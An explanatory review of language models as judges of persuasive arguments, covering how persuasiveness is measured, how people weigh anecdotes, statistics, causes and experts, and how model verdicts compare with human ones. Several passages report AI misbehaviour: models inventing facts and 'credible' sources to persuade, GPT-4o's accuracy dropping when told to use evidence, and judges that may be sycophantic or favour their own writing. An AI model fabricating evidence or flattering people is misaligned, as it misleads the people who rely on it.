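# Language models as judges of persuasive arguments: how reliable they are and how they weigh different kinds of evidence

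## What does it mean to judge how persuasive an argument is?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to the text it receives. People now use language models to write arguments and also to score essays, pick the winners of debates, estimate how far a message will move its readers, and choose the better of two chatbot answers so that the choices can be used to train another model. A model that makes any of these judgments is a *model judge*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its other common name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). It also gave the usual justification, which is that human evaluation is slow and costly, while a model can handle large numbers of texts and give reasons for each verdict.

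Whether those verdicts are any good depends on the question behind them, and "how persuasive is this argument?" can mean several things.

### Effect, impression and quality

Suppose a resident says at a town meeting, "Last spring a car hit my neighbour's son on Mill Road. He was eight. We need a speed camera there before it happens to another child." On a scale from 1 to 7, the audience's average support for a camera rises from 4.0 before the speech to 5.0 after it. When asked how convincing the speech was, the same people give it only 2 out of 5, because on reflection it described a single accident. A debate coach gives its logic the lowest possible mark because the speaker never said that the driver was speeding or that cameras slow drivers down.

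The numbers are invented, but researchers measure all three things. The shift from 4.0 to 5.0 is the speech's *persuasive effect*, or how much a text changes its audience's beliefs. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measured it in much the same way in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated their support again. The effect was the second rating minus the first, averaged over three readers. People might change their answers simply because they are asked twice, so the researchers also showed arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found that those ratings hardly changed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, guards against the same problem by comparing people's opinions after a persuasive conversation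 with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView provides a cruder measure of persuasive effect outside the laboratory. People post an opinion, invite objections, and award a delta symbol to any reply that changed their view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) checked model judges against these awards, treating them as the human verdict. A delta records only a yes or no from one reader, but that reader sincerely held the opinion and was not influenced by a wish to please an experimenter.

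The 2 out of 5 is *perceived persuasiveness*, which is how convincing a reader says a text is. Collecting it takes one question and no "before" rating, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of how much the text changed the reader's mind. *The Relative Persuasiveness of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal and Expert Evidence*, a 2002 conference paper on how Dutch readers respond to different kinds of support, describes an earlier experiment about whether a new cultural centre would make money. Readers rated an explanation of why it would succeed as stronger evidence than the story of one other town's centre, but the explanation did no more than the story to make them accept the claim. One possible reason is that readers noticed the difference in strength only when the researcher asked them to think about it. Within an audience, the people who call a text convincing may well be those whose minds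 it changed most, but this does not mean that, of two texts, the one with the higher average rating changes people's minds more.

The coach's mark concerns *argument quality*, which is how good an argument is by some stated standard, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. The most widely used standard, according to *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), comes from Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. It has three sides:

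- **Logical quality**, or cogency. The premises deserve acceptance, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough reason to draw it.
- **Rhetorical quality**, or effectiveness. The argument is fit to persuade its audience, through clarity, the author's credibility, suitable language, emotional appeal and a sensible order.
- **Dialectical quality**, or reasonableness. The argument helps to settle the disagreement, which includes dealing with the other side's objections.

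These headings, the eleven finer criteria under them and a score for overall quality make fifteen dimensions. The speed-camera speech does well on emotional appeal and clarity but badly on sufficiency of premises. It also does badly on objections, since it mentions none. A real example from the researchers' collection is similarly mixed. Its writer argues that people who strive for the common good can change the world forever, and cites Thomas Edison, George Washington and Martin Luther King. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, call the premises largely acceptable and relevant but leave open whether they are enough to support the conclusion.

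Rhetorical quality fits poorly into this scheme because it makes persuasion part of quality again. An expert who scores it is guessing how the argument affects other people, and nobody has measured whether the guess is right.

People also disagree about argument quality. Wachsmuth and Werner report that when three experts scored the 320 texts in the collection, their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. All three had helped create the scoring scheme. Longer arguments also tended to get better scores, which raises doubt about what the scores measure. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) reviews 83 later papers and finds the same two obstacles throughout: many competing notions of quality, and judgments that vary with the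 person judging. Two of the studies it discusses indicate that the audience often matters more for persuasion than the argument's wording. A model judge that disagrees with one human rater may therefore be doing no worse than a second human would.

### How a model judge reaches a verdict

A model judge works from a prompt, the text a user sends to the model. The prompt describes the task and the standard for judging, includes the argument or arguments, and specifies the form of the answer, often a single number or letter that another program can read.

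The wording of the prompt determines whether a model judges an argument's quality or its effect. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) had models rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a text was "a good opening speech to support the topic", following the instructions that human raters had received earlier. This rating concerns the speech's quality, or a general impression of it. Chen and colleagues had models judge the effect of replies to opinions posted on a forum. In one version of their prompt, the model played the person who had posted the opinion and decided whether a reply had changed "its own" view. In the other, it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. A model could do well on the speeches and badly on the forum replies, or the reverse, without being inconsistent.

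A judge can score one text at a time or make a *pairwise judgment*, choosing the better of two texts. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, showed models two arguments on the same topic, named one aspect of quality, and allowed only three answers: A, B or tie. Human raters find such choices easier than scores and make them more consistently, because they don't have to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Zheng and colleagues expected a similar advantage with models, since scores may miss slight differences between texts and are likely to change if the judging model changes. They also describe giving the judge a reference answer for comparison, which suits mathematics better than controversial questions, where there is no agreed answer.

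Two precautions are common. Models can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so Ocampo and colleagues ran each comparison three times and took the majority verdict. The verdict changed between runs in at most 7.75% of cases. The order of the two texts can also affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the texts swapped, and counted a win only if the same text won both times.

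Pairwise choices do not add up to a ranking by themselves. The usual tool for producing one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that gives every argument one positive number, its strength *s*, and sets the probability that argument A wins against argument B at

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A should win 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of the time. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 would give the same answer. In practice the strengths are unknown, and a program searches for the ones that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. These strengths also predict the results for pairs that no judge has compared. For example, if C has strength 2, A should beat C 60% of the time.

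Comparing only some of the pairs of arguments saves a great deal of work. The collection that Ocampo and colleagues used has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. If the topics are about equal in size, comparing every pair within each topic would take roughly 40,000 judgments, but the crowd workers who labelled the collection made 13,952.

One drawback of the formula is that it assumes all the arguments lie on a single line from weak to strong. If a judge always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit gives all three the same strength, which hides the cycle. Another drawback is that the fitted strengths don't show why an argument won. If a judge reliably picks the longer text, the strengths will largely measure length.

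### Agreement beyond chance

To compare a model's verdicts with people's, the obvious step is to count how often they match. The count flatters the model, because two judges who toss coins will match half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a person and a model each label the same 100 replies, each calls half of them persuasive and half unpersuasive, and they agree on 58. By chance, they would both say "persuasive" on a quarter of the replies and both say "unpersuasive" on another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.58 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.08/0.50 = 0.16, which means their agreement is 16% of the way from chance to perfect. Chen and colleagues use a conventional scale on which values this low count as "slight" agreement.

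Correcting for chance lowers the score more when most of the labels are the same. If both judges call 90 of the 100 replies persuasive, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and 86 matches give a kappa of only 0.22. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each reply that had won a delta with a reply to the same post that had not. Exactly half the human labels are therefore positive, and chance agreement is 50% however often the model labels a reply persuasive.

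A judge can have a low kappa and still rank speeches in the same order as people do. If a person gives four speeches 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, they agree on no score but rank the speeches identically. Sternlicht and colleagues found that strong models often ordered speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. They therefore report both a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less than wide ones and Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two judges put pairs of speeches in the same order. A smaller version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model had the higher kappa, and a larger version had the higher tau. Someone picking the best speech should care about the order, while someone deciding which essays pass needs accurate scores.

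### Kinds of evidence and kinds of appeal

A judge may respond to the kind of support an argument offers as well as to how strong that support is. The 2002 paper on Dutch readers distinguishes four *evidence types* and gives an example of each, all supporting the claim that relaxation rooms in offices sharply reduce sick leave. The first four examples below paraphrase that paper. The fifth type, an appeal to a general principle, is not among the paper's four, and its example is invented.

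| Evidence type | What it offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal | One case or illustration | Thomas Kepers has not called in sick since he began using the relaxation room at his office. |
| Statistical | A numerical summary of many cases | In a large study, companies with such facilities had 24% less sickness absence. |
| Causal | An account of why the result should follow | An hour's rest lowers pressure and stress, and so keeps staff healthier. |
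| Expert | An authority's opinion | Professor de Boer, a leading scholar of leisure and organisations, writes that such rooms reduce illness. |
| General principle | A rule the reader already accepts | Everyone who works needs rest to stay well, and office workers are no exception. |

The professor in the paper's example only repeats the claim, so he adds nothing to it but his standing. Principles are most useful when the dispute is about what is right. "An employer should not profit from work that makes people ill" is a reason to install the rooms, and no study of sick leave could confirm or refute it. Such disputes are common. Of the forum posts that Chen and colleagues collected, 44.7% defended a value judgment, 28.0% a claim of fact and 27.3% a policy.

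Much research on model judges uses an older division, Aristotle's three means of persuasion. *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a speech can persuade through the argument itself (*logos*), the character of the speaker (*ethos*) or the emotions of the listeners (*pathos*). These means are a poor match for the types of evidence, even if statistics and causes are placed under logos, experts under ethos and stories under pathos, because one piece of evidence can belong to more than one category. For example, "Professor de Boer's ten-year study found 24% less absence" contains both a number, which belongs to logos, and a credential, which belongs to ethos.

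Researchers also define ethos, pathos and logos differently. Chen and colleagues count personal experience as ethos. *Persua* (2022), a system that helps people write more persuasive posts, counts personal stories as pathos and puts concrete examples in a separate category. Aristotle treated the example as a form of argument, and so as part of logos. Chen and colleagues and *Persua* both count cited sources as ethos, but *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework that describes texts on fifteen dimensions, groups source attribution with statistics under logos. Aristotle defined ethos more narrowly than any of these, as the good sense, virtue and goodwill that speakers display in the speech itself, and he considered the testimony of witnesses to be outside the art of rhetoric. So a finding that models overrate "ethos" may concern famous names, cited sources or first-hand experience, depending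 on how the researchers labelled the arguments.

Only 42.2% of the forum replies relied on a single appeal, and nearly all of those used logos. Ethos alone accounted for 0.2%, or about a dozen of some 6,000 replies. Everyday arguments can therefore show what happens when a writer adds a credential to a reason, but they provide little evidence about credentials by themselves.

### When a preference counts as a bias

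A judge that usually picks the argument with the large study over the argument about Thomas Kepers has a preference. That preference may be reasonable, since the claim is about offices in general and one healthy employee proves little. A preference becomes a *bias* when some feature systematically affects the verdicts more than the stated standard allows.

Counting which arguments win doesn't show which features made the judge prefer them. Arguments with statistics may also be longer or better written, and any of these differences could explain the verdict. The cleanest test is a *matched pair*, two texts that differ only in the feature under study. For example, one version might cite "a researcher" and the other "a Harvard professor". If verdicts shift consistently in one direction across many such pairs, the title is biasing the judge, and the shift is not just random variation between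 runs.

Judgments of persuasiveness can be tested against two main standards: how human audiences respond and what good reasoning requires. The two partly overlap, because some practices that make an argument sounder also make it slightly more persuasive. *Persuasive Success and Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, a 2002 paper that compares experiments on persuasion with the rules of responsible argument, reports that messages persuade better when they spell out their supporting arguments (a correlation of about 0.14 across 18 studies), refute objections rather than ignore them (0.08 across 42) and name their sources (0.07 across 13).

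In other cases the standards conflict. The same paper finds that messages which mention an objection without answering it are less persuasive than messages which leave it out (−0.05 across 65 studies), even though leaving it out is arguably less honest. The conflict is starker in Anthropic's experiment, where researchers used four prompts to generate arguments. The most persuasive arguments overall came from the prompt that let the model invent facts, statistics and "credible" sources.

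A judge can therefore pass by one standard and fail by the other. If it rates an invented statistic as highly persuasive, it may be predicting readers' reactions accurately, which is useful to someone studying misinformation. But if it is grading a student's essay, the same rating rewards fabrication. A judge that gives the Mill Road speech a low mark may have assessed the logic correctly and still predict the town's decision poorly. A judge that favours whichever text comes first fails by both standards.

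Scholars of argument do not all accept any one detailed set of rules for what good reasoning requires. No one can say in advance how much weight a type of evidence deserves, because that depends on the claim it supports. The paper on Dutch readers points out that Thomas Kepers's experience is weak support for a claim about every office in the Netherlands, but could be quite good support for advising a colleague who resembles him to try the room. A judge that marked down every anecdote would assess the first argument correctly but underrate the second.

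## How do people weigh examples, statistics, causes and experts?

Researchers who study persuasion usually test types of evidence by giving different readers the same claim with different support. The cultural-centre experiment mentioned earlier comes from Hoeken's *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence* (2001). Hoeken gave 324 people a fictitious newspaper article about a council meeting in the Dutch town of Doetinchem. The mayor wanted to build a cultural centre, and some councillors feared that residents would end up paying for its losses. The mayor replied that the centre would make a profit within four years. Each participant read one of three arguments for this forecast, all 75 words long:

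- **Anecdotal.** A similar centre in Groningen had made a profit within four years. Hoeken chose Groningen because it is a poor match for Doetinchem: it is much larger, has a university and lies in a different part of the country.
- **Statistical.** The Dutch organisation of municipalities had studied 27 centres in towns of different sizes across the country. On average, they had made a profit within four years.
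- **Causal.** People from nearby towns were travelling a long way to see films and plays, a popular cinema in the area had burnt down, and Doetinchem had a growing number of well-off, educated residents, who tend to visit such places.

### What the arguments deserve

An argument from one example is only as strong as the example's similarity to the case in question. Groningen's centre may have succeeded because of the city's size and its students, so its success is weak evidence about how a centre would do in Doetinchem.

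Statistics need enough cases, and the cases must be representative. A random sample of 100 people estimates a percentage to within about 10 points, and a sample of 2,500 to within about 2. But even a large sample is poor evidence if its cases are unrepresentative. Hoeken gives the example that data on a hundred airports in developing countries may be of little use for predicting what a second airport would do for the Netherlands. The sample of 27 cultural centres is fairly good in both size and representativeness, although several centres could have lost money even if the average was a profit.

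A causal argument should cover the main factors that will decide the outcome. The mayor's reasons concern only visitors, not costs. Somebody might also rebuild the cinema.

No version of the article quoted an expert. An expert's opinion deserves weight if the expert knows the subject well and has no stake in the answer. The mayor has an obvious stake, while a national body that studies many towns probably has none. Agreement between experts adds little if they all rely on the same study.

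Sample size is also why psychologists call it an error to give a vivid story too much weight. *The narrative bias revisited* cites a 1977 experiment by Borgida and Nisbett in which a few personal accounts influenced students' choice of courses far more than average course ratings did. Suppose 200 students give a course an average of 4 out of 5, and three acquaintances give it 2. Including those three ratings lowers the average only to 3.97. A student who drops the course because of them gives three opinions more weight than 200. The student might still have a good reason if all three acquaintances share an unusual trait with the student, such as a weak background in mathematics, because similarity then matters more than numbers.

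### What readers believed and what they praised

By these tests, the evidence from the 27 centres should persuade more than the evidence from Groningen, and it did. The table also gives the figures for the causal argument, which readers rated highly but which did little to persuade them. Both ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Evidence | Acceptance of the forecast | Perceived quality of the argument | Correlation between the two |
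|---|---|---|---|
| Anecdotal | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.66 |
| Statistical | 4.17 | 3.95 | 0.58 |
| Causal | 3.62 | 3.91 | 0.38 |

Readers rated the causal argument about as highly as the statistics, but the statistics persuaded them more. The last column shows the same gap among individual readers. Those who rated the Groningen argument highly tended to accept the forecast, but this tendency was much weaker for the causal argument.

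Readers judged the mayor's forecast before they rated the mayor's reasons, which fits the earlier explanation that they noticed how strong the reasons were only when asked. They can't have been reading carelessly throughout, because the difference between one centre and 27 had already affected their answers. Hoeken also considers whether people think causal arguments are convincing without being convinced by them, as earlier research had found with colourful language. Distrust of the mayor fits the results less well, since readers who doubted the mayor should also have given the causal argument a lower rating for quality.

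The wording of the questions may also have contributed. The acceptance question was about whether the centre would make a profit, but most of the quality questions were about how well the argument showed that it would attract enough visitors. The mayor's causal reasons relate directly to visitors and only indirectly to profit, so a reader could find them strong and still expect a loss without contradiction.

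The type of evidence had a modest effect on belief. It accounted for 3% of the variation in acceptance and 11% of the variation in perceived quality. The experiment used a single topic and one example of each type, so a different statistic or a better anecdote might have changed the ranking of the evidence types.

### Twenty claims and a professor

A follow-up in *The Relative Persuasiveness of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal and Expert Evidence* dealt with that weakness by using twenty claims, including the one about relaxation rooms and sick leave. The researchers asked 160 rail passengers to rate how likely each claim was, from 1 to 5. Every passenger saw four claims with each type of evidence and four with none, and the ratings of claims without evidence served as a baseline.

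Anecdotes raised belief less than statistics, causes or experts did, and those three did not differ reliably from one another. In the averages for each claim, the type of evidence explained 69% of the variation, which the researchers call a very large effect. Those averages leave out most of the disagreement between people. In the analysis by participants, the type of evidence explained 17% of the variation.

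The quoted authorities added only a title and a book to the claim, and these persuaded readers about as much as a large study or an explanation did. Trusting such an authority isn't necessarily a mistake, since a leading scholar of workplace leisure has probably read the research. But readers couldn't check the scholar's competence or independence, and the experiment varied neither, so it can't show whether they would have noticed a bad expert.

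### When one case is as good as a statistic

One person's experience is better support for advising a similar colleague than for a claim about every office. The advice rests on an argument by analogy, which goes from one case to a similar one, while the claim rests on an argument by generalisation, which goes from cases to a whole class. In *When is Statistical Evidence Superior to Anecdotal Evidence in Supporting Probability Claims*, Hoeken and Hustinx tested whether readers respond to this difference.

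In three experiments, statistics persuaded readers more than anecdotes when the argument was a generalisation. When it was an analogy, the two were equally persuasive if the example resembled the case in the claim, but statistics were more persuasive if it didn't. Readers responded much as they should under the test of similarity. The Doetinchem result fits this pattern, because the forecast concerned one town and the example, Groningen, was deliberately chosen as a poor match.

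People do not always give less weight to an example that differs from the case in question. *The Relative Persuasiveness of Anecdotal, Statistical, Causal and Expert Evidence* describes an earlier experiment by Hoeken on whether extra streetlights would reduce burglaries in the town of Haaksbergen. Some participants read that burglaries had fallen by an average of 42% in 48 towns. Others read about a 42% fall in a single town, which was either very similar to Haaksbergen or very different from it. When asked, participants called the dissimilar town less relevant, but they accepted the claim to the same degree whichever version they had read. This may be because every version included the 42% figure, so a hurried reader could mistake even the single-town example for statistical evidence.

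### Why the pooled results disagree

Until the 1990s, reviewers commonly concluded that stories persuade more than statistics. Of the 19 experiments that Baesler and Burgoon reviewed in 1994, anecdotes persuaded more in 13 and statistics in only 2. But the anecdotes were often longer, more vivid and easier to understand. Statistics persuaded more when Baesler and Burgoon made the two types equally long, vivid and easy to understand. Hoeken also found no difference in vividness between his three arguments.

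Later researchers used meta-analysis, which combines many experiments into one estimate. Across 65 direct comparisons of stories with statistics, involving 13,113 participants, the average difference was equivalent to a correlation of 0.016. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.014 to 0.045, includes zero, which would mean no difference.

Strong preferences in opposite directions can average out to near zero. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that anecdotes persuaded more than statistics when readers were emotionally engaged, for example by a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected them personally. They found that statistics persuaded more when the threat was mild, or when the issue affected other people or had nothing to do with health.

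Psychological distance has a similar influence. In *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials*, Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus report that statistics become more persuasive relative to testimonials as an issue feels more remote. They suggest that people think about remote issues in abstract terms, which suit statistics, and about close ones in concrete terms, which suit personal stories. Their prediction is about how relative persuasiveness changes with distance, so a testimonial can still persuade more than a statistic on a remote issue, but by a smaller margin than on a close one.

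Whether statistics or narratives persuade people more also depends on the outcome measured. In a meta-analysis of health messages, *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), statistics had more influence on beliefs (what readers hold to be true) and attitudes (whether they favour something), while narratives had more influence on intentions (what they plan to do). Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found a partly similar split. Narratives increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, whereas the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the figures were local. A model judge could therefore agree with people about which text changes their beliefs or attitudes but disagree about which one makes them intend to act.

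*Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* pooled 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found that stories had a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.063, or about 0.4% of the variation in outcomes). Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. Printed stories may still persuade, but the overall figure is a doubtful benchmark for a model that judges only text.

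The order can vary by nationality too. Hornikx and Hoeken compared French and Dutch participants in *Cultural differences in the persuasiveness of evidence types and evidence quality*, with 600 participants in the first study. They found that the relative persuasiveness of the four types of evidence differed between the countries, so the Dutch rail passengers' low opinion of anecdotes may not be shared in nearby countries.

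Real arguments often combine an anecdote with statistics, and then it matters whether the anecdote is positive or negative. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, participants considered vitamin B-12 injections after seeing statistics about them. Adding a positive anecdote made no detectable difference, but adding a negative one made participants more likely to discount the statistics.

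### More facts, accurate or not

Recent experiments on persuasion by AI are much larger and measure how much information an argument contains as well as what type it is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts and evidence.

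The instruction to use facts moved opinions the most, by 10.60 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. These figures come from conversations, which the same experiments found to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message, so they don't transfer directly to essays or speeches.

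Arguments that contained more facts were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also told Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information and saw no gain in persuasion, but this raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which is too small a change to show much about how people respond to falsehood.

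Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied 18,978 conversations in which people or AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, tried to persuade a participant. Across 13 groups of conversations from the first two of their four studies, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

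In one test the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect on opinions fell by 4.2 points. Length, speed and number of claims changed together, so the researchers can't isolate the effect of the claims from this test. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

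The results don't show why extra claims help. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which is the hardest of the three to defend because ten false claims support a conclusion no better than one.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation and pay attention. David Rand, a co-author of the 2025 experiments, writes in a reply printed in Stetson University's *Bots, Facts, and Persuasion* that facts are the best way to change attitudes durably when people are paying attention, but that other methods are needed when they are not. Facts may also be less effective at changing what people do than what they think. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were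 less effective at getting people to take political action. In their own charity experiment, though, an AI that gave concrete facts about what donations achieve raised giving by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with an unrelated chat.

People therefore have no fixed ranking of evidence types for a model judge to match. A model that prefers the statistic on 27 cultural centres to the example of Groningen agrees with Dutch readers, but the same preference for numbers could put it at odds with patients weighing a treatment or people comparing two very similar towns. To show that a model overrates statistics relative to people, a researcher needs responses to the same claims from the relevant audience, measured on the same outcome.

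## How closely do model verdicts match human ones?

In several studies, the best models agree with people about which argument is better roughly as often as people agree with one another. They are weaker at predicting whose mind an argument will change. Published results range from "on par with humans" to barely above guessing, but much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked the models to match.

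### Two results from 2024

In 2024, Anthropic measured how far arguments moved human readers and also tried having models score the arguments' persuasiveness. The models' scores did not correlate well with the human results. Anthropic did not publish the size of the correlation, but it suggested three explanations. Models may favour arguments they wrote themselves. They may be sycophantic, shifting their stated opinion to agree with an argument regardless of its merits. Or they may not understand people and social situations well enough to judge what persuades.

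These explanations imply different errors. A judge that favours its own writing could still rank human-written arguments well. If a sycophantic judge added one point to every score, its ranking and its correlation with human verdicts would stay the same. Sycophancy lowers the correlation only if the judge gives nearly everything a top score, or is more lenient with some arguments than others for irrelevant reasons.

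The human measurements may also have been part of the problem. Each argument's score came from only three readers, and most readers moved by 0 or 1 points. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the arguments' true average effects have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.3 points, and individual readers vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.9. In a three-reader average, differences between readers contribute a variance of 0.9²/3 = 0.27, and differences between arguments contribute only 0.3² = 0.09. The arguments therefore account for a quarter of the variation in the scores, 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27). The highest correlation a perfect judge could expect is the square root of that share, or 0.5. With 50 readers per argument, it would be 0.92. A limit of this kind applies to any judge that researchers test against a handful of readers.

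The other early result was more favourable. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 833 political debates from debate.org, where users argued and other users voted. The models had to pick the side with the more convincing arguments or call a tie. GPT-4, the strongest model, agreed with the majority of voters in 60.5% of debates, about as often as an individual voter did (60.7%). Guessing would have been right 33% of the time. GPT-3.5 reached only 42.7%, and Llama 2 did worse than guessing.

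Rescala and colleagues also compared models with paid crowd workers, but on a different task. Each model or worker read a voter's personal details and a debate on abortion, gay marriage or capital punishment, then predicted which side that voter agreed with afterwards. GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time and the crowd workers 39.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reading the debates didn't help GPT-4 or the workers much. GPT-4 correctly predicted voters' pre-debate opinions 42.8% of the time from personal details alone, and the workers 39.3%. Predicting someone's final opinion is also easier than predicting a change of opinion, because a person who opposed abortion before a debate will usually oppose it afterwards.

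### Scoring speeches and comparing arguments

Sternlicht and colleagues later tested how well 23 models judge the quality of arguments, using 631 debate speeches on 76 topics, each scored by 15 experienced raters. Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems produced the rest. The researchers took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches, replaced one rater in each pair with a model, and checked whether agreement fell. Agreement did not fall for some of the models, and Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from Alibaba, agreed with the raters slightly more than they agreed with one another.

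Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) consistently did worse than larger ones. General ability predicted performance less reliably than size did. OpenAI's o3, one of the most advanced models tested, did poorly, and two small Qwen models had higher kappas than GPT-4o.

The strong models gave low scores mainly to the computer-made speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave human speeches about 4 out of 5, as people did. It gave speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. With a pass mark of 3, the average GPT-2 speech would pass with human raters but fail with the model, even though both rated it below the experts' speeches.

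Five of the best judges also scored new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts. No people rated the new speeches, so it's unknown whether they would agree. Bias towards a model's own writing doesn't fully explain the result, because models from Anthropic and Meta also scored GPT-4.1's speeches higher. The format may have helped, since GPT-4.1's speeches were neatly organised text and the experts' were transcripts of recordings.

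Models can be more lenient than people. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), a human and several models scored 73 claims from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same score as the human on only 19% of the claims, and its scores were generally higher. Its ranking of the claims was closer to the human's, with a Spearman correlation of 0.51 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Correcting a model's scores therefore requires measuring its error on the task at hand.

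Asking judges to choose the better of two arguments avoids differences in how strictly they score, but agreement can still be low. Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open-weight models compare arguments on logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given three example verdicts on the topic, matched the crowd worker's answer (A, B or tie) in 52.9% of comparisons. Random answers matched 35.8%, and always answering "A" would have matched about 47%.

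The paper gives this model a kappa of 0.493, which people usually read as moderate agreement, but the same calculation gave random answers 0.29, when they should score about 0. A rough correction can be made from the crowd workers' choices, which were A about 47% of the time, B about 40% and a tie about 13%. If the model chose them in the same proportions, chance agreement would be 0.47² + 0.40² + 0.13² ≈ 0.40, and kappa would be about (0.53 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.22.

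The model's ranking of whole arguments was closer to the human ranking than this suggests. Each argument took part in about 22 comparisons, so some of the errors cancelled out when the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.477 with the human one. The correlation was almost the same for logical (0.479), rhetorical (0.488) and dialectical quality (0.464). The model may be equally good at judging all three, or it may form one general impression of an argument and use it to score all three.

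Model verdicts matched one another far more closely than they matched human ones. The Llama model's ranking correlated at 0.82 with Qwen2.5-72B's. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) reports a similar pattern among leading models that evaluated debates. Their verdicts often agreed strongly, partly because some of the models came from the same family, but the consensus did not reliably match the official scores. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the first one is right.

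*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) reports the least favourable results. Five professional annotators and four models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1) assessed 51 debates, most of them between a person and an AI. On questions about the parts of an argument, such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had answered objections, the annotators had an average kappa of 0.86 with one another. No model averaged more than 0.3 with the annotators. On some questions, a model gave the same answer as people up to 81% of the time, but often because both chose the most common label.

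The models also rarely called a draw. GPT-4o did so in 2% of debates, compared with 24% for people. On average, the models picked the second debater, usually the AI, as the winner in 62% of debates, compared with 37% for people. Because the AI usually spoke second, the study can't separate a preference for AI writing from a preference for the second speaker. The models' verdicts were less consistent with their own scores than people's were. People chose the debater whose arguments they had scored higher 73% of the time, compared with 55% for the models.

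### Matching a majority and matching a person

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, report a result that looks much better. They used GPT-5-mini to judge arguments written by another model and compared its verdicts with those of 288 Americans. Each participant read 10 pairs of arguments for a ban on single-use plastics, drawn from a pool of 50 pairs, and chose the more persuasive argument in each, with no ties allowed. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while two participants who read the same pair agreed only 56.0% of the time.

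The two percentages measure agreement with different targets, so they don't show that the model is a better judge than people are. The model's 72.0% measures how often it agreed with the majority of dozens of readers, while the other percentage measures how often one reader agreed with another. On average, 65.2% of readers sided with the majority, which is the fairer comparison for the model's figure.

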